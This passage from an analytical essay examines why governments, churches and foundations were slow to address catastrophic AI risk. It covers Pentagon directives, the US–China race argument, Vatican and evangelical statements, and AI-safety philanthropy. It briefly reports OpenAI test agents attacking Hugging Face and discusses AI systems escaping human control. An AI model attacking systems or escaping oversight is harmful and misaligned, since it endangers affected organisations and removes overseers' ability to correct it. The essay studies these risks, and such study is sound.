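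In June, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order still addressed concern about control, but as a condition on faster adoption. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and told him to review it every year, partly so that AI systems would respect the chain of command.

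On 30 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for a four-star headquarters that starts work by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that cheap drones should destroy expensive weapons. The new command needs approval from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress was slow. Unlike the AGI committee, which had a legal deadline but no budget, the drone command had a full-time team reporting directly to Hegseth before Congress had authorised it.

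### NATO and China

NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. Like the Pentagon's, its principles for responsible use include the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The principles apply to systems that allied forces use themselves. The strategy's other main purpose is to keep the alliance's technological edge.

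China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms. In December 2021 the government submitted a paper to the UN weapons talks that urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. The Chinese armed forces publish much less about their rules than the Americans do, so it is hard to know how far they follow this advice.

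Both sides therefore had policies on control years before the warnings of 2026. These policies mostly covered weapons, and neither side let them stop it from competing.

### The race argument and the reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the race argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage, that China would try to build it whatever the United States did, and that a dictatorship that built it first could dominate everyone else. He concluded that "the United States must win". He also took the danger of losing control of superintelligence seriously, and thought a comfortable lead was the best protection, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a problem and still be ahead.

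Politicians usually leave out that last part. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that emergency regulation would make the country "lose the race to China", which he considered a danger to all Americans. According to eNCA, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations he promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", though Xinhua reports that he also promised to watch the technology closely. Some of their opponents shared the concern about China. Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for senators on Chinese access to advanced chips as well as AI testing.

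A simple calculation shows when the race argument works. Suppose that a country values leading in AI at 100 points, a world where neither side leads at 50, and a world where its rival leads at 0. A catastrophe that destroys both countries counts as −900. If anyone races, there is some chance of catastrophe, and if both race, each has an even chance of leading. The numbers are invented, but they give these average results for the country:

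| What the two countries do | If racing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe | If racing carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| The country races and its rival pauses | 90 | 0 |
| Both race | 40.5 | −45 |
| The country pauses and its rival races | −9 | −90 |

At a 1 percent risk, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. At 10 percent, racing is still better if the rival races, but pausing is better if the rival pauses. With these values, pausing becomes the better response to a rival's pause once the risk passes 5 percent.

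A leader who thinks the danger is tiny will race whatever the rival does, while one who takes it seriously will want to stop but needs a way to check that the rival has stopped too. Trump and Johnson both said that the fears were overblown, so they may have been racing as much from disbelief as from rivalry. The two are hard to separate, since a government that wants to race also has a motive to believe that the danger is small.

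Critics reply that both sides lose if either loses control, so rivals have a common interest in preventing it. Danzig wrote in 2018, for example, that AI systems released by accident abroad "could become as much our problem as theirs". *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that once leaders believe their country's survival depends on being first, they will race even if nobody is close behind.

Critics of the race disagree about what to do instead. Sears wanted governments to treat humanity's survival as a security matter. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry asked in the subtitle of *Existential security* (2023) whether that would mean "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that ordinary risk management supports lasting cooperation better than the language of threats does.

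### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Relations between their governments were poor. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips for two years, and in July China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Their agreement shows that rivalry does not always keep governments from seeing a shared danger in losing control.

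But they gave up very little by agreeing. Keeping a human in charge had been written American policy since 2022, and few leaders want to let a machine make their most important decision. The statement did not define human control or provide for inspections. It also did not cover AI that analyses warnings of an attack, which could mislead a president who still makes the final decision. The statement came three years and eight months after the commission on AI had recommended seeking such a promise, and Russia did not join.

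The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a similar history. President Richard Nixon had given up America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them of little military use, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme. In both cases the rivals found it easiest to agree to give up things they did not much want. The narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China made in 2026 also fits this pattern, since sharing information about accidents does not require either side to slow down. A pause on more capable AI would be much harder, because each side would have to give up something it wants and check that the other was complying.

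### What rivalry leaves unexplained

Great-power rivalry cannot explain the early part of the delay. For more than a decade after 2001, the American armed forces were mainly fighting insurgents and terrorists. Canter (2024), in *The Department of Defense, Offset Strategies, and the Prioritization of Great-Power Threats*, dates the Pentagon's shift towards Russia and China to between 2014 and 2018, and attributes it more to changes within the organisation than to changes in the threat. Bill Joy's essay and Nick Bostrom's first papers on the subject appeared well before competition with China became a priority. The Pentagon may have overlooked these writings because of a general habit of looking for enemies, but the thin evidence at the time could also explain it.

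Armed forces can also take a danger seriously when it doesn't come from an enemy. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up a strict inspection programme called SUBSAFE, and it has not since lost a submarine certified under it. The armed forces also fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. These measures cost money and slowed work, but the Navy kept SUBSAFE going for the rest of the Cold War.

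Both measures protected against failures in equipment the armed forces owned, and a particular officer was responsible for each submarine or warhead. The most capable AI systems belong to companies, and no service is in charge of preventing one from escaping. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig argued that the Pentagon's rigid divisions lead it to give too little weight to AI and cyber operations, which do not fit neatly within one service. This problem of divided responsibility would exist even without a rival.

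Rivalry may even have brought AGI to the Pentagon's attention sooner. The committee that Congress created has to study adversaries' pursuit of AGI as well as the technology's risks, and a bill about safety alone might not have got into the defence act. Governments had also been paying attention to AI for years. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argued in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that the idea that law simply lags behind technology is a myth, because governments had been funding and promoting AI through national strategies since at least 2017. If they are right, rivalry affected what governments wanted from AI more than when they noticed it.

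By late 2026, the remaining gap was in the rules for general systems. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, covers weapons and expressly excludes cyber capabilities. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were software the company was testing and used no physical weapon, so the directive would not have applied even if the Pentagon had been running them.

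## The view that institutions see new dangers in old terms, and the record of the churches

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy didn't cover software like OpenAI's agents because they were written with weapons in mind. On this view, staff at most institutions similarly translate a new subject into questions they already know how to answer, and leave out whatever doesn't fit. This can happen even when nobody doubts the warning and the institution is free to address it, as a pope is free to write about any subject.

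### What translation leaves out

The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *How Institutions Think* (1986) that institutions give their members ready-made categories that influence what they notice and forget. A warning about AI usually goes to whichever office has dealt with something similar, and that office responds to the part it recognises. For this reason, a UN crime institute that had invited Nick Bostrom to explain superintelligence went on to study policing.

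Churches have long experience with the questions AI raises about human dignity, work, truth and war. A bishop can ask whether a hiring program treats an applicant as a person, whether an employer may replace his workers with AI, whether a faked video is a lie, and who is to blame when a drone kills a child. But he could answer all four questions without considering whether people might lose control of AI, which depends on how the machines behave.

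This explanation can be tested, though it can look irrefutable because every institution has to use some vocabulary. If it is right, churches will have written early and in detail about the parts of AI that match their usual questions, and made specific requests of governments about them. They will have reached loss of control late, treated it briefly and asked for little.

### The Vatican from 2016 to early 2025

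The Vatican had good access to experts. In 2016, its Pontifical Academy of Sciences held a workshop on the power and limits of AI. According to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), church leaders have also met executives from companies such as Google for nearly a decade, in talks known as the Minerva Dialogues.

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which works on bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Rome Call supports new regulation, especially of technologies that could threaten human rights, such as facial recognition. It does not mention superintelligence, loss of control or extinction.

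Little in the six principles is specifically Catholic. Companies and governments were publishing very similar lists at the time, so the omission may have come as much from the Vatican's partners as from its own habits of thought.

Pope Francis went further in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, which asked countries to adopt a binding international treaty on AI. He wrote that some new technologies may pose "a risk to our survival". He also warned that if we try to control everything, we "risk losing control over ourselves", but he meant human self-mastery, not control of machines.

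The Vatican dealt with the danger more directly in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025, the same month as the first full international scientific report on AI safety. The note has more than 110 numbered paragraphs, and advanced AI comes up in four places.

*Antiqua et Nova* describes AGI as something many researchers hope to build, and reports that others fear it could "eclipse the human person", even if the possibility is hypothetical. It then defines intelligence according to Catholic teaching, as something that belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and includes moral judgement and the desire for truth. It concludes from this definition that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

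That may be right, but the argument for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on it. A chess program beats its opponent without understanding anything in the Catholic sense, and a system that seized computers to reach its goal wouldn't need to understand anything either. The drafters asked what AI is instead of what it can do, and they had a much richer tradition to draw on in answering that question.

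The note comes closest to discussing loss of control in a paragraph on responsibility. It says that as AI models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish", but also that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". The warnings dispute this second claim, and the UN's scientific panel contradicted it in 2026. The paragraph ends by asking, without answering, how to make sure that AI works for people and not against them.

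The Vatican discusses human survival under the heading "AI and Warfare". It says that it is "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of mass destruction, and that some researchers therefore see an "existential risk". But most of the researchers who warn of extinction, including Bostrom, do not begin their arguments with weapons. The Vatican urges "serious attention" to the danger, though in the next paragraph it calls misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing".

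The document returns to AGI in a section on God, where it observes that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines. It then discusses the danger of idolatry, because people may look to AI for a meaning that only God can give them.

The note's requests to governments closely follow the old questions. It asks for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, laws that keep companies accountable for what their AI does, careful regulation of false content, and regulators who watch for excessive surveillance. None of these measures deals with a system that escapes a careful operator's control. The translation view predicts this omission, but the drafters may also have been brief on the subject because they thought AGI was hypothetical.

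The pope also makes law in Vatican City, which introduced AI rules in January 2025. The rules ban discriminatory and manipulative uses and set up a five-member commission to oversee AI there. They impose a *binding duty*, but it is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### Leo XIV

Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with industrial labour. He said AI posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". He was treating AI as a new case of the problems Leo XIII had addressed, which helps explain why he took it up so early in his papacy and why he began with those concerns.

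Pope Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter from the pope and carries much more authority than a note from Vatican departments. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the main changes from *Antiqua et Nova* are this greater authority and a wider scope, since Leo did more than add AI to Catholic social teaching as an extra topic.

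ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that the encyclical called for robust regulation and a slowdown in the technology. The encyclical therefore counts as *stated policy* on advanced AI. Whatever the pope's reasons, a slowdown would give researchers more time to work on loss of control.

At the launch, where Christopher Olah of Anthropic also spoke, Leo said one of his reasons was that he had heard "very troubling voices" in the industry warn of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, and he had concluded that AI "needs to be disarmed", according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). The loss of control he feared was over weapons.

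In August Pope Leo XIV spoke to Catholic legislators at a meeting on "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence: Challenges, Chances and Control". He called this one of the defining questions of the age in his *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*. He also warned of three dangers that popes had raised long before AI. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, reports that he spoke of algorithms creating a new form of domination, of "economic colonialism" and of a threat to the family.

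Pope Leo's language changed on 28 September, about three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when a reporter on the papal plane asked what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. Leo said that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that experts' concerns were not "fake news". He wanted study and dialogue to make sure AI "does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). An answer to a journalist is not formal teaching, and he named no particular law, but he spoke of AI destroying humanity without mentioning weapons, work or idolatry.

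A month later, on 30 October, Pope Leo combined the new concern with an old one. He wrote that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". His description could fit any advanced AI. But according to Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, he was asking the governments about to meet in Geneva to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

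### Protestant, Orthodox, Jewish and Muslim responses

American evangelicals considered machines with superhuman abilities before the Vatican did. In April 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Most of its twelve articles cover familiar subjects such as medicine, sexuality, work and war. In the last article, the signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities but did not fear this, because "nothing we create will be able to thwart His redemptive plan for creation".

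The view that institutions see new dangers in old terms does not explain this response well, because the signatories had considered the idea of very capable machines and found a reason in their faith not to be afraid. A believer who is sure that God will not let an invention end human history has less need to ask whether it can be switched off.

But trust in God's plan does not always make people passive. The US Catholic bishops shared that trust, and in 1983 they published a long letter on the danger that nuclear war posed to creation. In June 2023 the Southern Baptists passed a resolution asking government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care. It recommended approaching the technology with hope, without embracing it uncritically or rejecting it out of fear.

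In May 2025 two evangelical pastors who had advised Donald Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent him an open letter. They wanted America to lead in AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but not to build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This is a plainer version of the loss-of-control argument than anything in the Vatican's note four months earlier. The pastors were not writing for a denomination, so the letter does not count as a *mention* by any church.

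Other churches and faiths mostly joined efforts already under way. The Anglican bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, sat on the House of Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. In June 2023 the World Council of Churches, which includes most Anglican and Orthodox churches, urged governments to regulate AI quickly. Jewish and Muslim representatives, including a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, signed the Rome Call in January 2023, and the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, signed it in April 2024. They all signed after the release of ChatGPT, but the principles they endorsed dated from 2020 and did not address loss of control.

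Old religious terms can fit the new danger well. In Jewish legend, a rabbi in Prague makes a clay servant, the golem, and has to take away its life when it runs out of control. Norbert Wiener used the story in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) to discuss machines that follow instructions too literally. The Vatican instead chose the idols of the Psalms, which "have mouths but do not speak". An idol, unlike the golem, is dangerous because of what people believe about it rather than what it does. Using old terms therefore doesn't explain the delay by itself, because it matters which old story people use.

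### Churches and elected governments compared

If short horizons were the main reason for delay, churches should have been among the first to respond. A pope normally serves for life, he has no voters to please, and his institution is nearly two thousand years old. The Vatican also has no AI industry to protect and no arms race to win. The dates on which four bodies first clearly mentioned loss of control or extinction from AI do not follow the length of their leaders' terms:

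| Institution | Term of its leaders | First clear mention |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Up to 5 years between elections | September 2021 |
| UN Secretary-General | 5 years, renewable | July 2023 |
| European Commission | 5 years | September 2023 |
| Vatican | Normally for life | January 2025 |

If Francis's remark about technology and survival counts, the Vatican's date moves to December 2023, when the Vatican released his message, but it still comes last. A long time horizon is evidently not enough to make an institution notice the danger early.

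Short horizons may still do harm in other institutions. Legislators may delay because of elections, while churches delay for other reasons. Churches employ few people who understand machine learning, and companies have no legal duty to tell them anything. A long horizon can also encourage delay, because an institution that thinks in centuries may feel no need to hurry. *Rerum Novarum*, for example, appeared more than a hundred years after the first cotton mills.

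The Vatican has been much quicker to recognise a new danger in the past. In February 1943, two and a half years before Hiroshima, Pope Pius XII told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that an uncontrolled nuclear reaction could cause a catastrophe for the whole planet. He was describing a technical failure, so the Church could name an unfamiliar danger without first recasting it as a question of dignity or war. He probably knew about the danger because physicists in the Academy, such as Max Planck, had explained the science. A pope who asked leading AI researchers about superintelligence in 2016 would have heard mostly scepticism, which suggests that thin evidence and experts' doubts, as well as the Vatican's vocabulary, held it back.

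### The churches' reply

Church writers can answer that they saw the danger and addressed its root cause, since a machine gains power only because people build it, connect it to things that matter and profit from it. The Vatican insists that only a human being is a moral agent, and it objects to the concentration of power over AI "in the hands of a few powerful companies". On this account, greed and fear of competitors drive the race to build systems that nobody understands, and talk about a machine's goals can distract from its owners' motives.

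This reply is strongest against the slower kind of catastrophe, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Anyone who had read the Vatican's warning that humanity could become "enslaved to its own work" would recognize the danger in Critch and Russell's automated companies. Few government documents from before 2025 described that danger as well as the Vatican did.

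The appeal to human dignity is weaker when the developers have good motives. A small, accountable laboratory that respected every worker and sought no power could still train a system with the wrong goals, because nobody has a reliable way to check what a capable system will do. Concern for human dignity gives the laboratory a reason to look for such a method but does not provide the method itself.

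The two concerns can also lead to different policies. People who mainly fear concentrated power may want many organisations to have advanced AI, perhaps through models published for anyone to use. Those more worried about loss of control may prefer a few developers under close inspection, because each additional developer adds to the chance of a serious mistake and nobody can recall a published model.

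A person can hold both concerns, though. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, helped promote the Rome Call and signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Slowing development would leave the leading companies with less power and give researchers more time to learn to control their systems. Leo could therefore ask for a slowdown in May 2026 on grounds of human dignity, four months before he spoke publicly of AI destroying humanity.

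## The view that private philanthropy crowded out other funders

Private donors had been funding research on the dangers of AGI for many years by the time the Vatican wrote about it in 2025. Most of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If its grants discouraged governments and other foundations from funding this research, the people most worried about AI helped cause the delay they complained about.

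That could have happened in three ways:

- Officials saw private money going into the field and concluded that it did not need public money.
- Other foundations left the subject to a funder much richer than the rest.
- Open Philanthropy's link with effective altruism made catastrophic AI risk look like the property of one movement, and outsiders avoided it.

### How economists measure crowding-out

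Crowding-out is a fall in other funders' spending caused by one funder's spending. Economists measure it as the amount lost for each dollar added. Suppose a government agency plans to spend $10 million on a subject, a foundation then gives $4 million, and the agency cuts its own spending to $7 million. The rate of crowding-out is

(10 − 7) ÷ 4 = 0.75, or 75 cents per dollar.

The subject still gains, because it now has $11 million. If the agency had instead raised its spending to $12 million, that would have been crowding-in of 50 cents per dollar.

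Private philanthropy reduces a subject's total funding only if each donated dollar displaces more than a dollar from other funders. Ordinary crowding-out therefore can't explain why catastrophic AI risk received so little money in total. It could explain why so little of that money came from governments, which matters because officials pay attention to what they fund.

Most studies of crowding-out test whether government grants displace private gifts. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled the published estimates in 2017 and found that about two thirds showed private giving falling as government support rose, while the rest showed it rising. In experiments, an extra government dollar reduced giving by 64 cents on average, but in studies of real donations it raised giving by 6 cents. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) used the tax records of more than 8,000 American charities and estimated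 that each grant dollar reduced private giving by about 75 cents, mostly because charities put less effort into fundraising after winning a grant. Research funding seems to behave differently. Margaret Blume-Kohout and colleagues estimated in 2009 that each extra federal dollar for the life sciences at American universities brought in another 33 cents from other sources.

Fewer economists have studied whether private money displaces public money, which is the question for AI. Elizabeth Becker and Cotton Lindsay found in 1994 that private gifts to American public colleges displaced government money almost dollar for dollar. In 2014 Garth Heutel looked at charities more broadly and found no statistically clear effect. One private donor can also attract others. In an experiment by Dean Karlan and John List, a development charity raised more when it named the Gates Foundation as the source of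 a matching grant, presumably because people trusted the foundation's judgement, so a less trusted name might not have helped.

### Who paid for what

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history based on 323 documented events, records almost no grants before 2014. The table combines its figures with figures from news reports and the funders.

| Date | Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety, whole year | $1.19 million |
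| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety, whole year, including $30 million for OpenAI | $43.2 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University | $55 million over five years |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety, whole year | $81.7 million |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Further support for CSET | $42 million |
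| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | AI safety | About $32 million |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | First group of Horizon fellows in Washington | Nearly $3 million |
| 2023 | US National Science Foundation (NSF), with Open Philanthropy | Research on safe AI systems | $20 million over two years |
| 2023 | British government | Taskforce on advanced AI | £100 million |
| 2025 | Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | AI's effects on people and communities | $500 million over five years |

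*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that Open Philanthropy's total funding for "potential risks from AI" had reached $196 million by December 2021, though not all of it went to work on existential risk. One recipient, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also does a lot of work on semiconductors and national competition. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) puts the total at $330 million by 2023 and calls the foundation the field's main grantmaker.

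It has since become much bigger. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three quarters of the total from the funders listed. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the foundation admits that it provides a "concentrated share" of the philanthropic money.

### Whether private money replaced public money

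Fifteen years passed between Bill Joy's essay and Open Philanthropy's first significant spending on AI safety, so its grants can't explain that part of the delay. In 2015 it spent only $1.19 million, about a thousandth of what the US government spent on unclassified AI research that year, and officials are unlikely to have thought that was enough to deal with the problem.

Governments spent almost nothing on catastrophic AI risk, so private donors had little public funding to displace. Public spending might have grown after 2015 if those donors had not stepped in, but officials gave other reasons for holding back. In 2016 the White House council argued that concerns about superintelligence should hardly affect policy, an argument that did not depend on who was paying for research. Public funders also did not treat related subjects as already covered by private donors. In 2017 the Pentagon's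 research agency, DARPA, started programmes on making AI decisions explainable and on checking the safety of autonomous machines that learn.

Andreoni and Payne's result suggests that private philanthropy may also have reduced applications for government funding. A research group with a sympathetic donor has little reason to spend months applying to a government agency whose reviewers may never have heard of its subject. The agency then receives few proposals and sees no demand. Coefficient Giving says it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to get its grantees to find more donors, so some had evidently relied on it heavily. But it was mainly thinking of policy groups, and nobody has measured how many applications researchers didn't write because they had private funding.

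The best-documented case of private and public funders working together suggests that philanthropy drew in public money rather than displacing it. In February 2023 the NSF, which pays for much of America's academic computer science, invited proposals for a programme it ran jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set aside $10 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million for the agency to distribute. If that was all the private money, the NSF planned to spend three dollars of its own for every dollar it received.

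The terms suited people worried about loss of control. Applicants had to state precisely what "safe" meant for their system and provide rigorous evidence for it, and the agency ruled out projects that would make AI safer only as a by-product of making it more accurate. It wanted researchers to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the danger Nick Bostrom had described. By June 2024 it had announced $10.9 million for 11 projects (Cooper, 2024).

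This is only one small programme. The NSF may have taken its share of the money from other computer science research. If so, private money changed what the agency funded without increasing what it spent. The NSF might also have set up a similar programme on its own after ChatGPT's release, though it issued the call less than three months later, so it must have planned most of the programme before then.

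Private donors also funded work that public bodies later used. Coefficient Giving says it funded a test of AI systems' hacking skills that national safety institutes adopted, and research on controlling untrustworthy models that Britain's AI Security Institute took up. The foundation is describing its own successes, but a new government institute would have found it harder to start work in 2023 without existing tests and trained people.

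*A Genealogy of AI Safety* goes further and concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This is doubtful, because the dataset contains only $335 million of itemised grants from all funders from 2024 to mid-2026, less than the *Bulletin* attributes to Coefficient Giving for 2025 alone. Still, several governments began to spend tens of millions of dollars while private giving was high and rising, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought private giving made their own funding unnecessary.

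### Why other foundations stayed away

A foundation has better reasons than a government to leave a subject to a richer funder. Suppose a policy group needs $2 million and Open Philanthropy will cover whatever it can't raise elsewhere. If another foundation gives $500,000, Open Philanthropy gives $500,000 less and the group's budget stays the same. The other foundation has in effect saved Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, $500,000, and would do more good in a field without such a wealthy funder.

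Some of Open Philanthropy's defenders use the same reasoning when critics blame its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 for speeding up the race to build AGI. According to Campos and Schiff, they reply that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money from somebody else, or slightly earlier than it did. If so, the grant crowded out other funders almost completely. But a fashionable technology company has many more potential backers than a small institute that studies extinction.

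For some groups, a large donor's grants depend on other funding instead of displacing it. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, because policy advocates lose influence if they seem to belong to a single donor. A group that insists on raising half its budget elsewhere can accept $500,000 from Coefficient Giving only after it has raised $500,000 from others. Each outside dollar therefore lets the group accept another from Coefficient Giving, and a shortage of other donors limits how much Coefficient Giving can give.

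Open Philanthropy said that each of the other philanthropists it advised on AI gave "far less" to the issue than it did. They may have been relying on Open Philanthropy, or they may have been less worried about AI.

Large traditional foundations made their clearest choice about AI funding on 14 October 2025, when Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and six others promised an average of $100 million a year (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025). MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists their five priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Loss of control is not on the list, and the examples under "security" are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending.

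These foundations had money for AI and chose to spend it on other aspects of the technology. They may have thought that other funders were already addressing catastrophic risk, but most of their priorities were subjects they had funded for years, so a habit of seeing new problems in old terms would explain their choices just as well. MacArthur's history supports the second explanation, because it shows that a foundation can lose interest in a catastrophic risk without being crowded out. In 2021 MacArthur decided to stop funding work on nuclear weapons, although it was one of the largest private donors in that field and nobody was waiting to take its place.

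Large foundations don't generally avoid subjects that already have many funders. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024.

Recent growth in funding is also hard to reconcile with strong crowding-out. The *Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving to increase its AI safety grants from $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026. It expects the other funders it lists to grow faster, from about $150 million to nearly $800 million. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice. Most of the increase also comes from OpenAI's foundation and from funders already devoted to the cause, while the big traditional foundations are still largely absent.

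### One movement's cause

Funders may also avoid a field because of who else supports it. A funder who dislikes effective altruism, for example, may stay away from a field even if effective altruist donors have spent very little on it.

The association is well documented. For *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the study to warn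 about "monoculture" and heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at institutes that study existential risk, had explained in 2021 why this might put others off. They thought research on human extinction was "commendable and overdue", but objected that the dominant approach tied it to "a niche belief system championed mainly by an unrepresentative, powerful minority". Those beliefs were that technology should help people become something more than human, that the best future contains the most total happiness, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress.

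Few governments or churches would accept that. But people can oppose the death of everyone now alive without accepting it, and Cremer and Kemp recommended studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best. They later said that some senior colleagues had tried to stop them publishing, mostly for fear of offending funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified.

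The association became more damaging in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor. He was on trial for fraud when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) on 13 October 2023. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, as did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing bill.

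Critics told Bordelon that the money was drawing attention to speculative dangers, and a former head of the board that oversees congressional ethics wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued "ideological diversity".

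The law allows non-profits to pay such fellows, and other organisations do the same. Horizon also listed its fellows' workplaces on its website, so Lazzaro (2023) overstated the secrecy by writing in *Fortune* four days later that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". But a later *Washington Examiner* headline, "Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence", still identified Horizon by its connection to the movement.

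People inside the field thought the association had drawbacks. Some AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity and off-putting views among their movement's mistakes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned that equating AI safety with existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and could turn people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. Coefficient Giving accepts that conservative groups benefit from donors who are identifiably conservative, and says some of these groups may not be a good fit for Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

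None of this shows that a particular institution stayed away because of effective altruism. The NSF issued its joint call, with Open Philanthropy's logo at the top, three months after FTX collapsed. Britain created its taskforce and held the Bletchley summit in 2023, when the movement's reputation was at its worst. The association may have done more harm among academics and traditional foundations than among governments.

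Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Catastrophic AI risk seemed to belong to one movement partly because hardly anyone else had taken it up. Both supporters and critics told Bordelon that the fellows had found places in Washington mainly because Congress had so few technical staff of its own. Their presence probably sped up Congress's attention to the danger in 2023, but it also made some people suspicious of the subject.

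### Evidence that could settle it

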